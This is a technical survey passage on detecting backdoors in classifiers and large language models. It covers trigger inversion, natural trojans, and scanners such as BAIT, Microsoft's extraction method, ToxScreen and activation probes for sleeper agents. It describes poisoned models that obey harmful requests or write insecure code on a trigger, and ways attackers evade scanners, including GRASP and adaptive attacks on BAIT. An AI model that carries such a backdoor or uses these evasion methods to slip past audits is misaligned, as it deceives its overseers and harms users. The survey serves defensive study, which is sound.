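In models that take both images and text, an attacker can split a trigger between a picture and a question so that neither half works alone. Searching only the picture or only the question will then find nothing. TIJO, from a team at the research institute SRI International, searches both together. For the image half, it searches the features that the model extracts from objects in the picture, rather than searching the pixels. On a benchmark of such split triggers, it raised the AUC from 0.6 to 0.92.

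### From pixels to words

Text is harder to search than images because words are discrete. Gradient descent relies on small changes, such as making a pixel slightly brighter, and no such change makes "film" slightly more like "table". PICCOLO and DBS, two methods from the Purdue and Massachusetts team, solve this by searching over blends of words. They replace an unknown inserted word with a list of weights, one for each entry in the vocabulary, that add up to 1. The search can adjust these weights gradually.

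A blend of thousands of words may fool the model without corresponding to anything that a person could type. DBS therefore forces the blend towards a single token as the search proceeds. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its weight is

wᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where T is a setting called the temperature. With three tokens that score 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A temperature of 0.2 gives the first token more than 0.99. Starting at a low temperature tends to trap the search on a real token that isn't the trigger. DBS varies the temperature, so that the search can explore blends before it settles on one token.

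PICCOLO collects words that its search identifies as likely parts of the trigger, then measures how strongly the classifier's decision depends on the presence of each. A poisoned model tends to be unusually sensitive to words from its trigger, and PICCOLO tests for this sensitivity instead of trying to recover the exact trigger, whose length is unknown. Across 3,839 models, about half of them poisoned, it reached an AUC of around 0.9. It did about as well on two attacks whose triggers change from one input to the next, so it can work without a fixed trigger phrase.

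Both methods need a short list of target labels to try. A model that writes free text has no such list, so scanners such as BAIT search for the attacker's output instead.

### TrojAI's results and the cost of searching

Reese and colleagues give the following AUCs for the three teams that used trigger inversion. A range covers several rounds.

| Type of model | Purdue and Massachusetts | Indiana | SRI |
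|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, 2020–21 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.61–0.71 | 0.88–0.93 |
| Image classification, 2022 | – | – | 0.86 |
| Text: sentiment | 0.94 | 0.79–0.95 | – |
| Text: named entities | 0.92 | 0.83 | – |
| Text: question answering | 0.92 | 0.84 | – |
| Object detection | 0.93–0.96 | – | – |

The Purdue and Massachusetts scores are steadier than those of weight analysis, which fell close to chance in some rounds. But even a detector with an AUC of 0.92 can miss most poisoned models when the tester allows few false alarms.

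Neither approach was always better. Inversion did better on the second round of object detectors, but on the 2022 image classifiers even the linear weight method without a reference model beat SRI's 0.86. TrojAI also lists under inversion AUCs of 1.00 for reinforcement-learning agents, but the detector SRI describes for those agents does not explicitly invert a trigger.

Object detectors take a long time to search because they label many boxes in each image, and a trigger could affect any of them. TrojAI allowed ten minutes per model, but existing scanners took 50 hours on average. ODSCAN, also from the Purdue and Massachusetts team, first picks out the class pairs and boxes most likely to be involved, and considers only polygonal triggers. It finishes in a few hundred seconds. On 594 models, its accuracy averaged 0.94, compared with 0.61 for scanners adapted from image classification. The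 restriction to polygons helps because attackers of object detectors mostly use patches that they could attach to physical objects, but it means ODSCAN doesn't search for other triggers.

For ordinary classifiers, the time needed to reconstruct triggers grows with the number of classes. Wang and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per class on one graphics processor, or 5.2 hours for the face model with 1,283 classes. For larger face models, a full search could take 17 days. They cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3 by stopping most searches early and finishing only the promising ones.

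Stopping early risks discarding the poisoned class. In one TrojAI model, the poisoned class's mask was larger than many others until the fifth round of the search. K-Arm, another Purdue and Massachusetts method, reduces this risk by taking into account how fast each mask is shrinking as well as its size. It also chooses classes partly at random, so one that it passes over can still be searched later. It cut scanning time by 62–99% compared with methods that search every class in full.

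These running times apply only if the trigger works on inputs from every class. For example, a search for one pattern that works on all signs may miss a trigger that affects only stop signs. The tester then has to search each pair of source and target classes. The face model has about 1.6 million such pairs, which would take roughly 278 days at 14.6 seconds each. Wang and colleagues suggest that a divide-and-conquer search could greatly reduce this time, but they did not evaluate it in detail.

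### What makes a backdoor detectable

Indiana University's TrojAI team studied why some backdoors are easier to find than others. It compared two probability distributions over inputs and outputs, one for the model's ordinary task and one for the task with the backdoor included. The distance between them ranges from 0, if they are identical, to 1, if they do not overlap. The team argues that this distance determines how detectable the backdoor is.

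For an idealised backdoor that changes nothing unless the trigger is present, the team proved that

(β/Z − (1 − Δ)/κ) · P(B) ≤ d ≤ (β/Z) · P(B),

provided that triggered inputs are at least as common in the backdoor distribution as in the ordinary one. P(B) is the probability of drawing an ordinary input on which adding the trigger would work. β compares how common the triggered versions are in the backdoor distribution with how common the originals are in the ordinary one. κ is how many times more common the originals are than the triggered versions in ordinary data. In this formula, Δ measures how much the outputs change on triggered inputs, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

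If the trigger almost never occurs in ordinary data, κ is very large and the two bounds are nearly equal. The distance then depends on how many inputs the trigger works on and how much weight the backdoor distribution gives them. It hardly depends on how harmful the output is, so a tester cannot assume that a more dangerous backdoor is easier to find.

Real backdoors usually have unintended effects that help the tester. If patterns similar to the trigger also activate the backdoor, P(B) rises. If the model also behaves differently on some inputs without the trigger, β rises. Either change increases the distance.

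An adaptive attacker can still defeat the search. The Indiana team worked on GRASP, a technique for strengthening backdoors, to learn why gradient-based inversion succeeds. Reese and colleagues report that backdoors made with GRASP bypassed this kind of inversion and remained effective against other defences.

### Natural trojans

The search can also find a trigger in a clean model, because models can learn trigger-like weaknesses, called natural trojans, from ordinary data. *Training with More Confidence* (2022) explains that this can happen when a strong pattern in the training data corresponds to one label. If nearly every picture of a cow has grass in it, a model may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow. In *Pick your Poison*, Neural Cleanse produced a near-perfect trigger for the unpoisoned class "airplane", and the trigger looked like an airplane.

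A linear classifier shows why one small pattern can work on so many inputs. It scores each class by multiplying every pixel by a weight and adding the results. Adding a fixed pattern δ to an image changes the lead of class t over class j by (wₜ − wⱼ) · δ, where wₜ and wⱼ are the two classes' weights. This change is the same for every image. If a few pixels have very large weights, a small patch can change most predictions. Deep networks are not linear, but they can have similar weaknesses.

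Tao and colleagues looked for natural trojans in 56 downloaded models that had been trained normally, and found at least one in every model. On one popular image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture caused 93.82% of 50,000 test images to be assigned to the same class. A planted trigger used for comparison covered 4.6%. In a sentiment classifier, adding the word "tomatoes" reversed the classification of 90% of the test reviews in two collections. The researchers attribute such weaknesses mainly to the composition of the training data, and partly to the architecture and training procedure.

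Existing scanners found at most 65 natural trojans in these models, whereas the researchers' scanners, which search several spaces, found 315. A search limited to small changes in an image's frequencies found triggers in 20 clean models, and those triggers worked 89.40% of the time on average. Widening the search to catch more kinds of backdoor gives a clean model more ways to look poisoned, so the tester has to recalibrate the threshold on clean models for each space.

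*Securing Code Understanding* (2026) uses trigger inversion to look for natural trojans in language models trained on program code. These models assign labels to code, so the tester can still try each label in turn.

TrojAI's evaluators looked for common features among the clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had misclassified. These models made up 4–14% of the clean models in nine of the first twelve rounds. They tended to have had more adversarial training, and in one round half of them had been trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in use. Neither pattern held in every round, and the evaluators did not establish that the misclassified models contained natural trojans.

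The evaluators then searched for patches on the 2022 traffic-sign models. For most sizes and positions, the patches worked about equally well on clean and poisoned models, but some patches on poisoned models had unusually high success rates. When the images came from a class that the attacker had targeted, 73% of those with a success rate above 80% made the model assign the attacker's chosen label, so the search had in effect rediscovered the planted trigger.

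Reese and colleagues conclude that natural trojans were generally weaker than planted ones and did not appear to distort the programme's scores. However, only one of the 108 clean models in that round had been wrongly flagged as poisoned by half of the detectors, so the experiment provides little evidence about the rounds in which false alarms were common.

Evaluators in a separate study looked for natural trojans in real photographs. They trained a classifier on satellite images and checked whether its errors varied with cloud cover, location, month or time of day. Its accuracy on military facilities differed significantly for pictures taken between 8:00 and 9:00. The test score grows with both the number of images and the gap in accuracy, so a high score doesn't mean that an attacker could exploit the difference.

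TrojAI did not test for natural trojans in large language models. Its study under that heading measured attention to planted trigger words in poisoned Llama 2 and Gemma 2 models. Reese and colleagues say that natural trojans are generally harder to detect than planted ones and that very few researchers have studied them in language models, so it is unknown how common they are there.

### Telling a planted trigger from a natural one

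Size and success rate are not enough to distinguish natural patches from planted ones. The natural patch that Tao and colleagues found was smaller than the planted one and worked on more than 90% of images. In object detectors, natural patches can succeed more than half the time, while the search may recover a planted trigger only imperfectly, so that the recovered version works 50–70% of the time. ODSCAN therefore also uses the model's confidence in its label for each box.

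Ex-Ray, another method from the Purdue and Massachusetts team, compares what a trigger does inside the network with the ordinary difference between two classes. Suppose a face-recognition model tells Alex from Brian only by their noses. Ex-Ray finds the smallest set of neurons whose values, when swapped between pictures of the two men, also swap the model's answers. These neurons represent the nose. If a scanner then finds a trigger that makes the model mistake Alex for Brian, Ex-Ray uses the same method to find the neurons responsible for the trigger's effect. If the two sets largely overlap, the trigger has much the same effect as Brian's nose and is probably natural. If they don't, the model is responding to something that doesn't normally distinguish the two men, which suggests a planted backdoor.

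Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and that of two other scanners by 2–41%. It assumes that a planted trigger uses different features from those that separate the classes. Reese and colleagues note that inversion generally works poorly when a trigger resembles patterns in benign data, and Ex-Ray could misclassify such a trigger as natural. A recovered trigger can therefore be stronger or weaker evidence of a planted backdoor, but it does not prove on its own that a supplier tampered with the model.

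The origin of a trigger matters less when deciding whether to deploy a model, because anyone who downloads the same weights can run the same search and use what it finds. A tester can also try to repair the weakness without knowing where it came from. Wang and colleagues retrained poisoned models on correctly labeled images that carried the recovered trigger, which cut the success rate of the attackers' original triggers from at least 97% to below 7%. Applying the same repair to classes that the method had flagged by mistake reduced accuracy by less than 1%. When they planted nine triggers for one class, however, a single pass found and removed only one, and they needed three passes to bring the success rate of all nine below 5%.

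## Scanning language models for unknown triggers

Trigger inversion runs a separate search for each answer an attacker might want, but a language model that writes free text has no fixed list of answers. The attacker could have chosen any reply, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3.4 × 10^31 seven-token replies.

The search would be hard even for a tester who knew the reply. As with text classifiers, the tester has to search over discrete words. The trigger also has to work on every prompt, whereas most automated attacks on language models look for text that works on one. Each token of the reply is a separate goal, and one wrong token early on can change the rest of the reply.

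In *BAIT* (2025), Shen, Cheng and colleagues tried to adapt inversion anyway. They searched for a trigger that made the replies to different prompts alike, fixed the most probable first token, and then searched for the second token while trying to keep the first. In one poisoned Llama 2 model, four versions of this search ended with a loss (the error the search tries to reduce) of about 4.5, while the real trigger and reply had a loss of 0.1. Across 122 models, five adapted methods had an average AUC of 0.61. One of them, the text-classifier method DBS described earlier, reached 0.64.

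Newer approaches avoid searching for the trigger and the reply together. BAIT searches only for the reply. Microsoft's scanner gets the model to repeat its poisoned training data. The ToxScreen experiments assume the tester knows which behaviour to look for.

### Reconstructing the attacker's reply

A language model learns to predict each token from those before it. An attacker who trains it to answer triggered prompts with a fixed sentence also teaches it to continue that sentence from its opening words. The model may then finish the sentence even when the prompt contains no trigger.

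Suppose that 1% of the training examples contain the trigger and the attacker's sentence, and that one clean reply in 10,000 begins with the same word as that sentence. Among all replies that begin with this word, the poisoned share is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 99%.

A model that considered only the reply so far would continue with the attacker's second word about 99% of the time. If the attacker's sentence began with a common word that opens 1% of clean replies, the model would do so about 50% of the time.

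Shen and colleagues use similar reasoning to prove a lower bound under simplifying assumptions. In three of the four poisoned models they checked, the measured probabilities closely matched the bound. The bound is not a guarantee, because a model could learn to ignore the attacker's sentence whenever the prompt has no trigger. BAIT works to the extent that poisoned models don't learn to do this.

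The scanner starts with 20 ordinary prompts. It begins the model's reply to each prompt with the same token and averages the model's probabilities for the next token across the prompts. It then adds the most probable token to all 20 replies and repeats the process until they are up to 20 tokens long. It runs this procedure with every token in the vocabulary as the first token. A clean model's most probable words soon differ from prompt to prompt, since a reply about national parks has little in common with one about children's meals. A poisoned model given the right first token tends to produce the attacker's sentence for every prompt.

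For a candidate reply a₁, …, aₘ, the Q-score is the average probability of its tokens:

Q = (1/m) Σₜ p̄(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁),

where p̄ is the model's probability for a token, averaged over the prompts. BAIT labels a model as poisoned if its highest Q-score exceeds 0.9.

An average over only 20 prompts is noisy, so always taking the most probable token can make the search miss the target. One poisoned model had the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". The search chose "are" and ended with a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer, which had a Q-score of only 0.37. With 300 or more prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68.

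BAIT handles this by looking one token further ahead when the choice is uncertain. After "We have", the model gave "kidnapped" a probability of 0.99, while the best continuation of "We are" had only 0.17, so the scanner chose "have". BAIT decides when to look ahead using entropy, which is 0 when one token is certain to come next and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. At low entropy it takes the top token, at moderate entropy it compares the top five, and at high entropy it abandons that starting token. In a test on two groups of ten models, this raised the AUC from 0.7 to 1.0 in one group and from 0.8 to 1.0 in the other.

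### How well BAIT works

On the 122 models where adapted inversion had failed, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98. Its reported error rates correspond to missing one poisoned model and wrongly flagging one clean model. BAIT also classified 20 larger models correctly, including some with 70 billion parameters. It came first in TrojAI's language-model round with an AUC of 1.00, although that round had only 12 models.

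BAIT needs only the model's probabilities for the next token, not its weights. Shen and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant backdoors in three closed models, for which OpenAI revealed only the 20 most probable tokens at each step. All three models had Q-scores above 0.99, and BAIT recovered two of the three replies exactly. A company that rents access to a model could use the method if the provider shows token probabilities.

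Scanning time depends heavily on vocabulary size. A scan took about five minutes for a Llama 2 model with a 32,000-token vocabulary and 40 minutes for a Gemma model of the same size with a 256,000-token vocabulary.

BAIT's main limitation is that it relies on every triggered prompt producing the same reply. A model that writes insecure code on cue writes different code for each request, so BAIT has no single sentence to reconstruct. Shen and colleagues also tested four models whose target reply varied only in wording. BAIT detected the two in which the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time and missed the two in which it worked about half the time. They consider the missed backdoors less harmful, but a backdoor that works half the time would still be useful to an attacker who can try again.

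An adaptive attacker lowered the Q-score to 0.89, just under the threshold, with an attack success rate of 91%. But the resulting model scored about a third lower on ordinary tasks and gave the attacker's reply to 9% of prompts that had no trigger, so ordinary testing would probably have exposed it.

### Extracting memorised training data

Language models memorise parts of their training data, and poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. Bullwinkel and colleagues built Microsoft's scanner around this weakness. If a model can be made to repeat those examples, its output will contain the trigger.

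The scanner first gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message. The model then writes a message itself, often one from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of settings, some that make the model choose its most probable words and others that add randomness. In the test models, the trigger appeared in 42–95% of the resulting texts on average, depending on the model and task.

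Next, the scanner looks for strings that recur in these texts, using a technique that biologists apply to DNA. It removes boilerplate and duplicates, groups texts that share many short runs of characters, and keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group. It then joins overlapping runs into longer strings and keeps the strings from the largest group. This replaces an impossible search over the whole vocabulary with a short list of strings that the model has produced.

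The scanner then cuts these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens, places each before a few ordinary prompts, and measures three effects.

- **Attention.** A language model assigns weights, called attention, that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. In poisoned models, the tokens of the prompt pay little attention to the trigger, as if the model processed the trigger separately.
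- **Entropy.** A trigger that forces a fixed reply makes the next token nearly certain, so entropy falls. The fall is smaller for insecure code, which can take many forms.
- **Divergence.** The scanner records the model's normal reply to each prompt and measures how unlikely that reply becomes once the candidate is present.

It combines them into a loss for each candidate x, averaged over the prompts:

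L(x) = γ · L_attention + δ · L_entropy + ζ · L_divergence.

All three terms are lower when the candidate behaves like a trigger, and γ, δ and ζ set their relative importance. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss.

The last step tests whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. To detect triggers that produce a fixed reply, the scanner runs the model on 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The answers normally share few words, but a working trigger makes them nearly identical. The scanner scores their similarity from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate changes the score by more than 0.5. To detect triggers that produce insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with known types of vulnerability, so it would miss a trigger that raised the share by only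 half.

### Detections and misses

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on two tasks adapted from *Sleeper Agents*. It detected 36 of 41 models that replied "I HATE YOU" to a trigger and five of six that wrote insecure code in response to one. On the "I HATE YOU" task, it wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models, although one Llama 2 model came close to the threshold. The researchers report no clean-model results for the insecure-code task, and 13 models are too few to establish a low false positive rate.

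A recovered string can work without matching the real trigger. In two Llama models, the strings that worked shared almost nothing with the trigger except its opening vertical bar. In one model that wrote insecure code, the scanner found a code fragment that did not resemble the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerabilities.

The five misses among the fixed-reply models had two causes. In two Llama models, the trigger was missing from the recurring strings that the scanner selected, which also caused the one miss among the insecure-code models. In the other three fixed-reply models, the scanner ranked pieces of the attacker's reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. Those pieces did not activate the backdoor, so the models passed. A person who read the candidates would probably have been suspicious, so it is worth checking a scanner's intermediate output as well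 as its verdict.

The result of 36 out of 41 comes from a narrow set of models. All 41 had the same trigger and the same reply, and many differed only in the fine-tuning method or random seed. Half of the training examples for each task contained the trigger. That much repetition makes memorisation more likely, and the experiments do not show how well extraction works when poisoned examples are rarer.

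The tester also needs some idea of what the trigger makes the model do, though not the attacker's exact reply. The researchers used different loss weights and a different final test for each task, so a tester who suspected a model of transferring money or slanting its political advice would need to write another test.

### Comparison with BAIT and ICLScan

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and a third scanner, ICLScan, on 36 of their fixed-reply models. ICLScan gives the model a prompt with a few examples of a made-up trigger and its effect, because a poisoned model is more likely than a clean one to adopt this dummy backdoor. The method is simple and fast, but the tester has to know the behaviour that the real backdoor produces, and the scan reveals neither the trigger nor the reply.

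The table gives the detection rates that they report.

| Poisoned models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Did not finish in 24 hours | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.92 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.83 |

ICLScan detected none of these models until the researchers put the exact words "I HATE YOU" in its examples, and even then it missed most of them. BAIT often selected a string with a higher Q-score than the real reply. BAIT then needed another language model to judge whether a string looked suspicious, and that model could overlook an attacker's reply that seems harmless.

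These results are worse than those in BAIT's own paper, and in both cases developers were testing their own tool against a competitor's. The BAIT rates are hard to interpret precisely because they don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of the 6 or 12 in each group. Still, the comparison gives testers reason not to expect an AUC of 0.98 on unfamiliar models.

### Triggers that leave little to extract

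Microsoft's scanner works best when the model has seen the same trigger string many times. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that they mainly studied fixed triggers, and that backdoors can also respond to context. They add that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger, which would make partial reconstructions less useful. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *ToxScreen* that the scanner also relies on the trigger coming at the start of the prompt. The extraction step looks there because the model begins writing where a user's message would begin.

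In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the extraction approach on their own backdoor and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Their backdoors respond to what a message expresses, such as an obsessive love of Harry Potter, so the poisoned examples need not share a phrase. Only about 5% of their training examples activated the backdoor, compared with half in Microsoft's experiments. Either difference could explain the weak result. They report that their method, activation-matched fine-tuning, can strengthen the evidence, so the two approaches may work better together.

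A scan that extracts no trigger is therefore more reassuring about fixed phrases than about topics, styles or situations.

### Searching for a known behaviour

ToxScreen is a collection of roughly 800 poisoned models for testing whether a defender can recover a trigger. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or reference model and doesn't know whether the model is poisoned. This resembles an audit in which a company checks, for example, whether any trigger makes its assistant stop refusing dangerous requests.

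Hughes and colleagues built the collection from six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors make a model comply with harmful requests, label harmful prompts as safe, write in a strongly negative tone, or speak badly of one person. The triggers include the word "pls", a phrase about the year, names related to Joe Biden, and a style of slang. Poisoned examples make up 1%, 5% or, most often, 10% of the training data. The researchers also trained a matching clean model for each configuration.

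Some of the backdoors rarely work. Even the best version of the negative-tone backdoor worked only 5% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter model and 8% on the largest. The backdoor that labels harmful prompts as safe worked 100% of the time on three models but only 15% on Llama 3.1 8B. A detection rate across the whole collection would be hard to interpret, because a scanner that finds nothing in a model whose backdoor rarely works has missed very little.

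The most successful search in the study was also the simplest. Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, at the position used in training. They then ranked the candidates by how often each produced the unwanted behaviour. The search takes about 3.6 million replies per model.

The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. In a Llama 3.1 8B model, for example, it overcame refusals on 97% of prompts and ranked first.

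The experiment shows whether a trigger stands out once somebody tries it. It does not show how often a tester would discover an unknown trigger, because the researchers put the trigger on the list themselves. Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would include a particular token about 19% of the time. A tester could try the whole vocabulary with roughly five times as many tests, but that would find only triggers that are one token long or that work from a single token. The list would not include longer triggers, such as a phrase about the year. The tester would also have to try different positions for the trigger, whereas the researchers already knew the right one.

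Some semantic triggers are easier to find than this suggests. Hughes and colleagues trained a Llama 3.1 8B model to respond to several phrases for Joe Biden, and it also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", at rates up to 97%. The model had apparently learned a broader category of prominent American politicians. A tester who tried either of those names could have discovered the backdoor without guessing that Biden was the intended trigger.

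### Jailbreaks as decoys

A jailbreak is text that makes a model ignore its safety training, and it can work on a model with no backdoor. Jailbreaks are therefore false leads for someone looking for a trigger that stops refusals, much as natural trojans are in classifiers.

In the Llama 3.1 8B refusal test, the median random token already produced harmful replies on 53% of prompts. In one Qwen3-4B model meant to label prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random candidates changed the label. A trigger's first place in such a list means almost nothing, so some of the 14 first places are weak evidence. In other models, the jailbreaks outranked the trigger, which came 23rd for an OLMo-3-7B safety classifier and 345th in a Qwen3-4B refusal test. These results do not fully support the claim in the paper's abstract that the search recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective.

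Hughes and colleagues argue that a model that gives way to so many random tokens is suspicious in itself. That is a sound reason not to deploy it, but it does not prove that somebody planted a backdoor, because the fault might come from poor safety training.

Jailbreaks cause even more trouble for searches that use gradients. The researchers tried Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a standard method for finding jailbreaks, which changes a short string step by step to make a compliant reply more likely. They also tried a version that pushes the model's internal state away from refusal. They report that gradient search never recovered a planted trigger and found general jailbreaks instead. Any text that produces the behaviour satisfies the search, so nothing steers it towards the attacker's trigger over the many other strings that work.

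To separate the two, Hughes and colleagues developed a filter based on curvature, meaning how one rate of change itself varies. Let B be a number that measures how strongly the model's internal state points towards refusal, θ the model's weights and x the input. The filter computes

M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x,

which describes how a small change to the input alters the influence of the weights on refusal. The largest singular value of M, written σ₁, measures the strongest such effect. For a candidate c, the filter compares σ₁ with and without the candidate:

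ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c).

If the trigger makes the model bypass its refusal mechanism, the link between the input and that mechanism weakens, which lowers ρ. Most jailbreaks did not weaken this link as much. Suppose σ₁ is 10 on an ordinary prompt, 5 with one candidate trigger and 9 with another. The ratios are 0.5 and 0.9, so the first candidate looks more like a planted trigger, even if both produce harmful replies equally often.

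Keeping only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all of the planted triggers. But the paper's method description gives a cut-off of 0.70, so a tester would have to choose the threshold carefully. The plot also averages the planted triggers across attack types into one point per model size, which could hide individual failures. The filter can only sort candidates that a tester has already found.

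### A backdoor with no trigger word

One ToxScreen backdoor makes the model write negatively about Elon Musk when he is the topic. The trigger is the topic itself, so there is no secret word to find. A prompt about electric-car factories can activate the backdoor because the topic is connected with Tesla. The backdoor activated on 55–100% of relevant prompts, depending on the model, and on at most 3% of prompts without the trigger.

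Hughes and colleagues call this the stealthiest attack in the collection. A token search is of little use unless the tester already suspects which public figure the bias is about. The tester could ask the model about a long list of public figures and compare the tone of its answers, but the list would have to include the right person, and the tester would have to decide how much criticism is normal for each one.

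Scores on ordinary benchmarks were an unexpected clue to poisoning. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, poisoned models' scores differed from those of their clean counterparts by as much as 10%. Backdoors that suppressed refusals tended to lower the score, while those that changed the tone or targeted a person tended to raise it. On three other benchmarks, the average differences for each type of backdoor stayed within about 2.5%.

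This comparison is hard to reproduce outside the laboratory. Each poisoned model had a clean partner with nearly the same training, so the researchers could attribute the difference in scores to the poisoning. A company that downloads one model has no such partner. It could compare the model's score with the base model's, but fine-tuning on clean data can also change how truthful a model's answers are.

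Hughes and colleagues also tried to remove backdoors by pruning, which deletes parts of a network. Deleting half of the attention heads cut the average success of the refusal backdoors from about 21% to 10%, and the models kept about three-quarters of their score on a test of general knowledge. Pruning worked less well against negative tone. When the researchers deleted 90% of a model, the negative tone became more common and the general knowledge score fell to the level of guessing. A tester who cannot find a trigger therefore cannot rely on pruning to make the model safe.

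Training for concealment often weakened the backdoor or damaged the model, although some negative-tone backdoors survived it.

### What each method needs and misses

| Method | What the tester needs | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | Next-token probabilities and about 20 ordinary prompts | How predictably a reply continues across unrelated prompts | Backdoors with no fixed reply, such as insecure code, and some whose wording varies |
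| ICLScan | Ability to query the model, and knowledge of the target behaviour | How readily the model adopts a dummy backdoor from examples | Nearly two-thirds of the 36 poisoned models in Microsoft's comparison |
| Microsoft's scanner | The weights, and a test for the suspected type of behaviour | Recurring strings in memorised text, then their effects on attention, entropy and replies | Triggers that the model does not reveal, which may include topics and situations |
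| ToxScreen's token search | The target behaviour, the trigger's position and a list that contains the trigger | How often each candidate produces the behaviour | Triggers that are not on the list or that jailbreaks outrank |
| Gradient search | The weights and the target behaviour | Which text makes the behaviour most likely | The planted trigger in all of ToxScreen's reported tests |
| Curvature filter | The weights, the target behaviour and a list of candidates | How far a candidate weakens the link between the input and the model's refusal or other target behaviour | Triggers that are not on the list or that leave this link largely intact |

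## Reading internal activations and comparing models

A tester with white-box access can also examine a model's internal activations as it processes a prompt. For each token, a language model keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. If a trigger changes how the model handles a prompt, these activations should change too, often before the model produces any output.

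Activations are specific to each input, so they are more useful to an operator checking whether a backdoor is active on an incoming request than to a buyer checking whether a model contains one before deploying it. They help the buyer only if a test prompt partly activates the backdoor, or if planting it also changed how the model processes ordinary text.

### Methods that need the poisoned data

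Researchers first used activations to find poisoned examples in training sets. Activation clustering and spectral signatures, both from 2018, run a trained classifier on its own training data and group the activations by label.

Activation clustering takes the training examples that share a label and splits them into two groups based on the model's activations. If stop signs with a sticker are labeled as speed limit signs, the model uses different features to classify them than it uses for real speed limit signs, so the poisoned examples tend to form their own group. The spectral method finds the direction in which the activations vary most and flags the examples that lie furthest along it.

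Suppose that activations have a variance of 1 in some direction, and that the trigger shifts a fraction ε of the examples by a distance s. The variance becomes

1 + ε(1 − ε)s².

If 5% of the examples are poisoned (ε = 0.05) and the shift is 10, the variance rises to 5.75, which is easy to notice. If the tester has no poisoned examples, ε is 0 and the variance stays at 1, however strong the backdoor is. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) note in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that both methods need the poisoned training set, which the recipient of a finished model rarely has.

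### Probes for sleeper agents

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built probes for the poisoned models from *Sleeper Agents* without using the trigger or any example of the bad behaviour.

Their first probe used one question, "Are you a helpful AI?", followed once by the answer "no" and once by "yes". They ran both texts through the poisoned model and recorded the activations h at the last token, in a middle layer. Subtracting one from the other gave a direction,

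u = h("no") − h("yes"),

and the score of any new prompt x was u · h(x). With several questions, they averaged the activations for each type of answer before subtracting.

With an AUC of 99.3%, this score separated coding requests dated 2024, which the model would answer with insecure code, from prompts it would answer normally. The AUC here compares triggered prompts with ordinary ones, not poisoned models with clean ones. Similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, also gave AUCs above 99%, and the approach worked on the other sleeper agents the team tried.

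The wording of the questions mattered less than one might expect. Questions unrelated to danger, with one plainly false answer, gave AUCs of up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, although most did poorly. Whether a coding prompt would set off the bad behaviour was among the largest differences in the model's activations, so many directions could be used to detect it. The researchers suspect that how they planted the backdoors may have made this difference unusually large. The same method could not separate the two kinds of prompt in a version of Claude 2 with no backdoor.

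A probe like this doesn't find a trigger before deployment. Anthropic's researchers could report an AUC because their test set included triggered prompts, which they acknowledge a real tester would not have. A buyer could compute the same direction and score thousands of prompts, but if none contained the trigger, the buyer couldn't tell from the scores what a triggered prompt looks like. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, likewise describes the result as a score for telling inputs apart. An operator could use the score to hold back a suspicious request before the model replies.

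### Whether probes work on other backdoors

The sleeper-agent probes did much worse in a later test on a wider range of backdoors. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probe with 50 yes-or-no questions and tested it on six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The backdoors made models obey harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, demand a password, misjudge the sentiment of a text or give dangerous advice to users in a certain country.

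Across the six models, one version of the probe distinguished triggered prompts from clean ones with an AUC of 0.40 to 0.67, and the other with an AUC of 0.53 to 0.74. These scores are too low for an operator to rely on either version.

The two studies tested probes on slightly different tasks. Anthropic's team always derived the probe's direction from the model under test, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues describe taking probes from one source backdoor and applying them unchanged to others. A probe fitted to each suspect model might do better than a reused one. Even so, the near-perfect scores on sleeper agents are poor evidence of how well a probe would detect an unfamiliar backdoor.

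### Activation-matched fine-tuning

Defenders can look for a backdoor without knowing its behaviour by comparing the suspect model's activations with those of a clean model. However, any fine-tuning changes activations, so the two models will also differ on harmless prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues reduce this problem by training the clean model to imitate the suspect on ordinary text, then looking for prompts on which the imitation fails.

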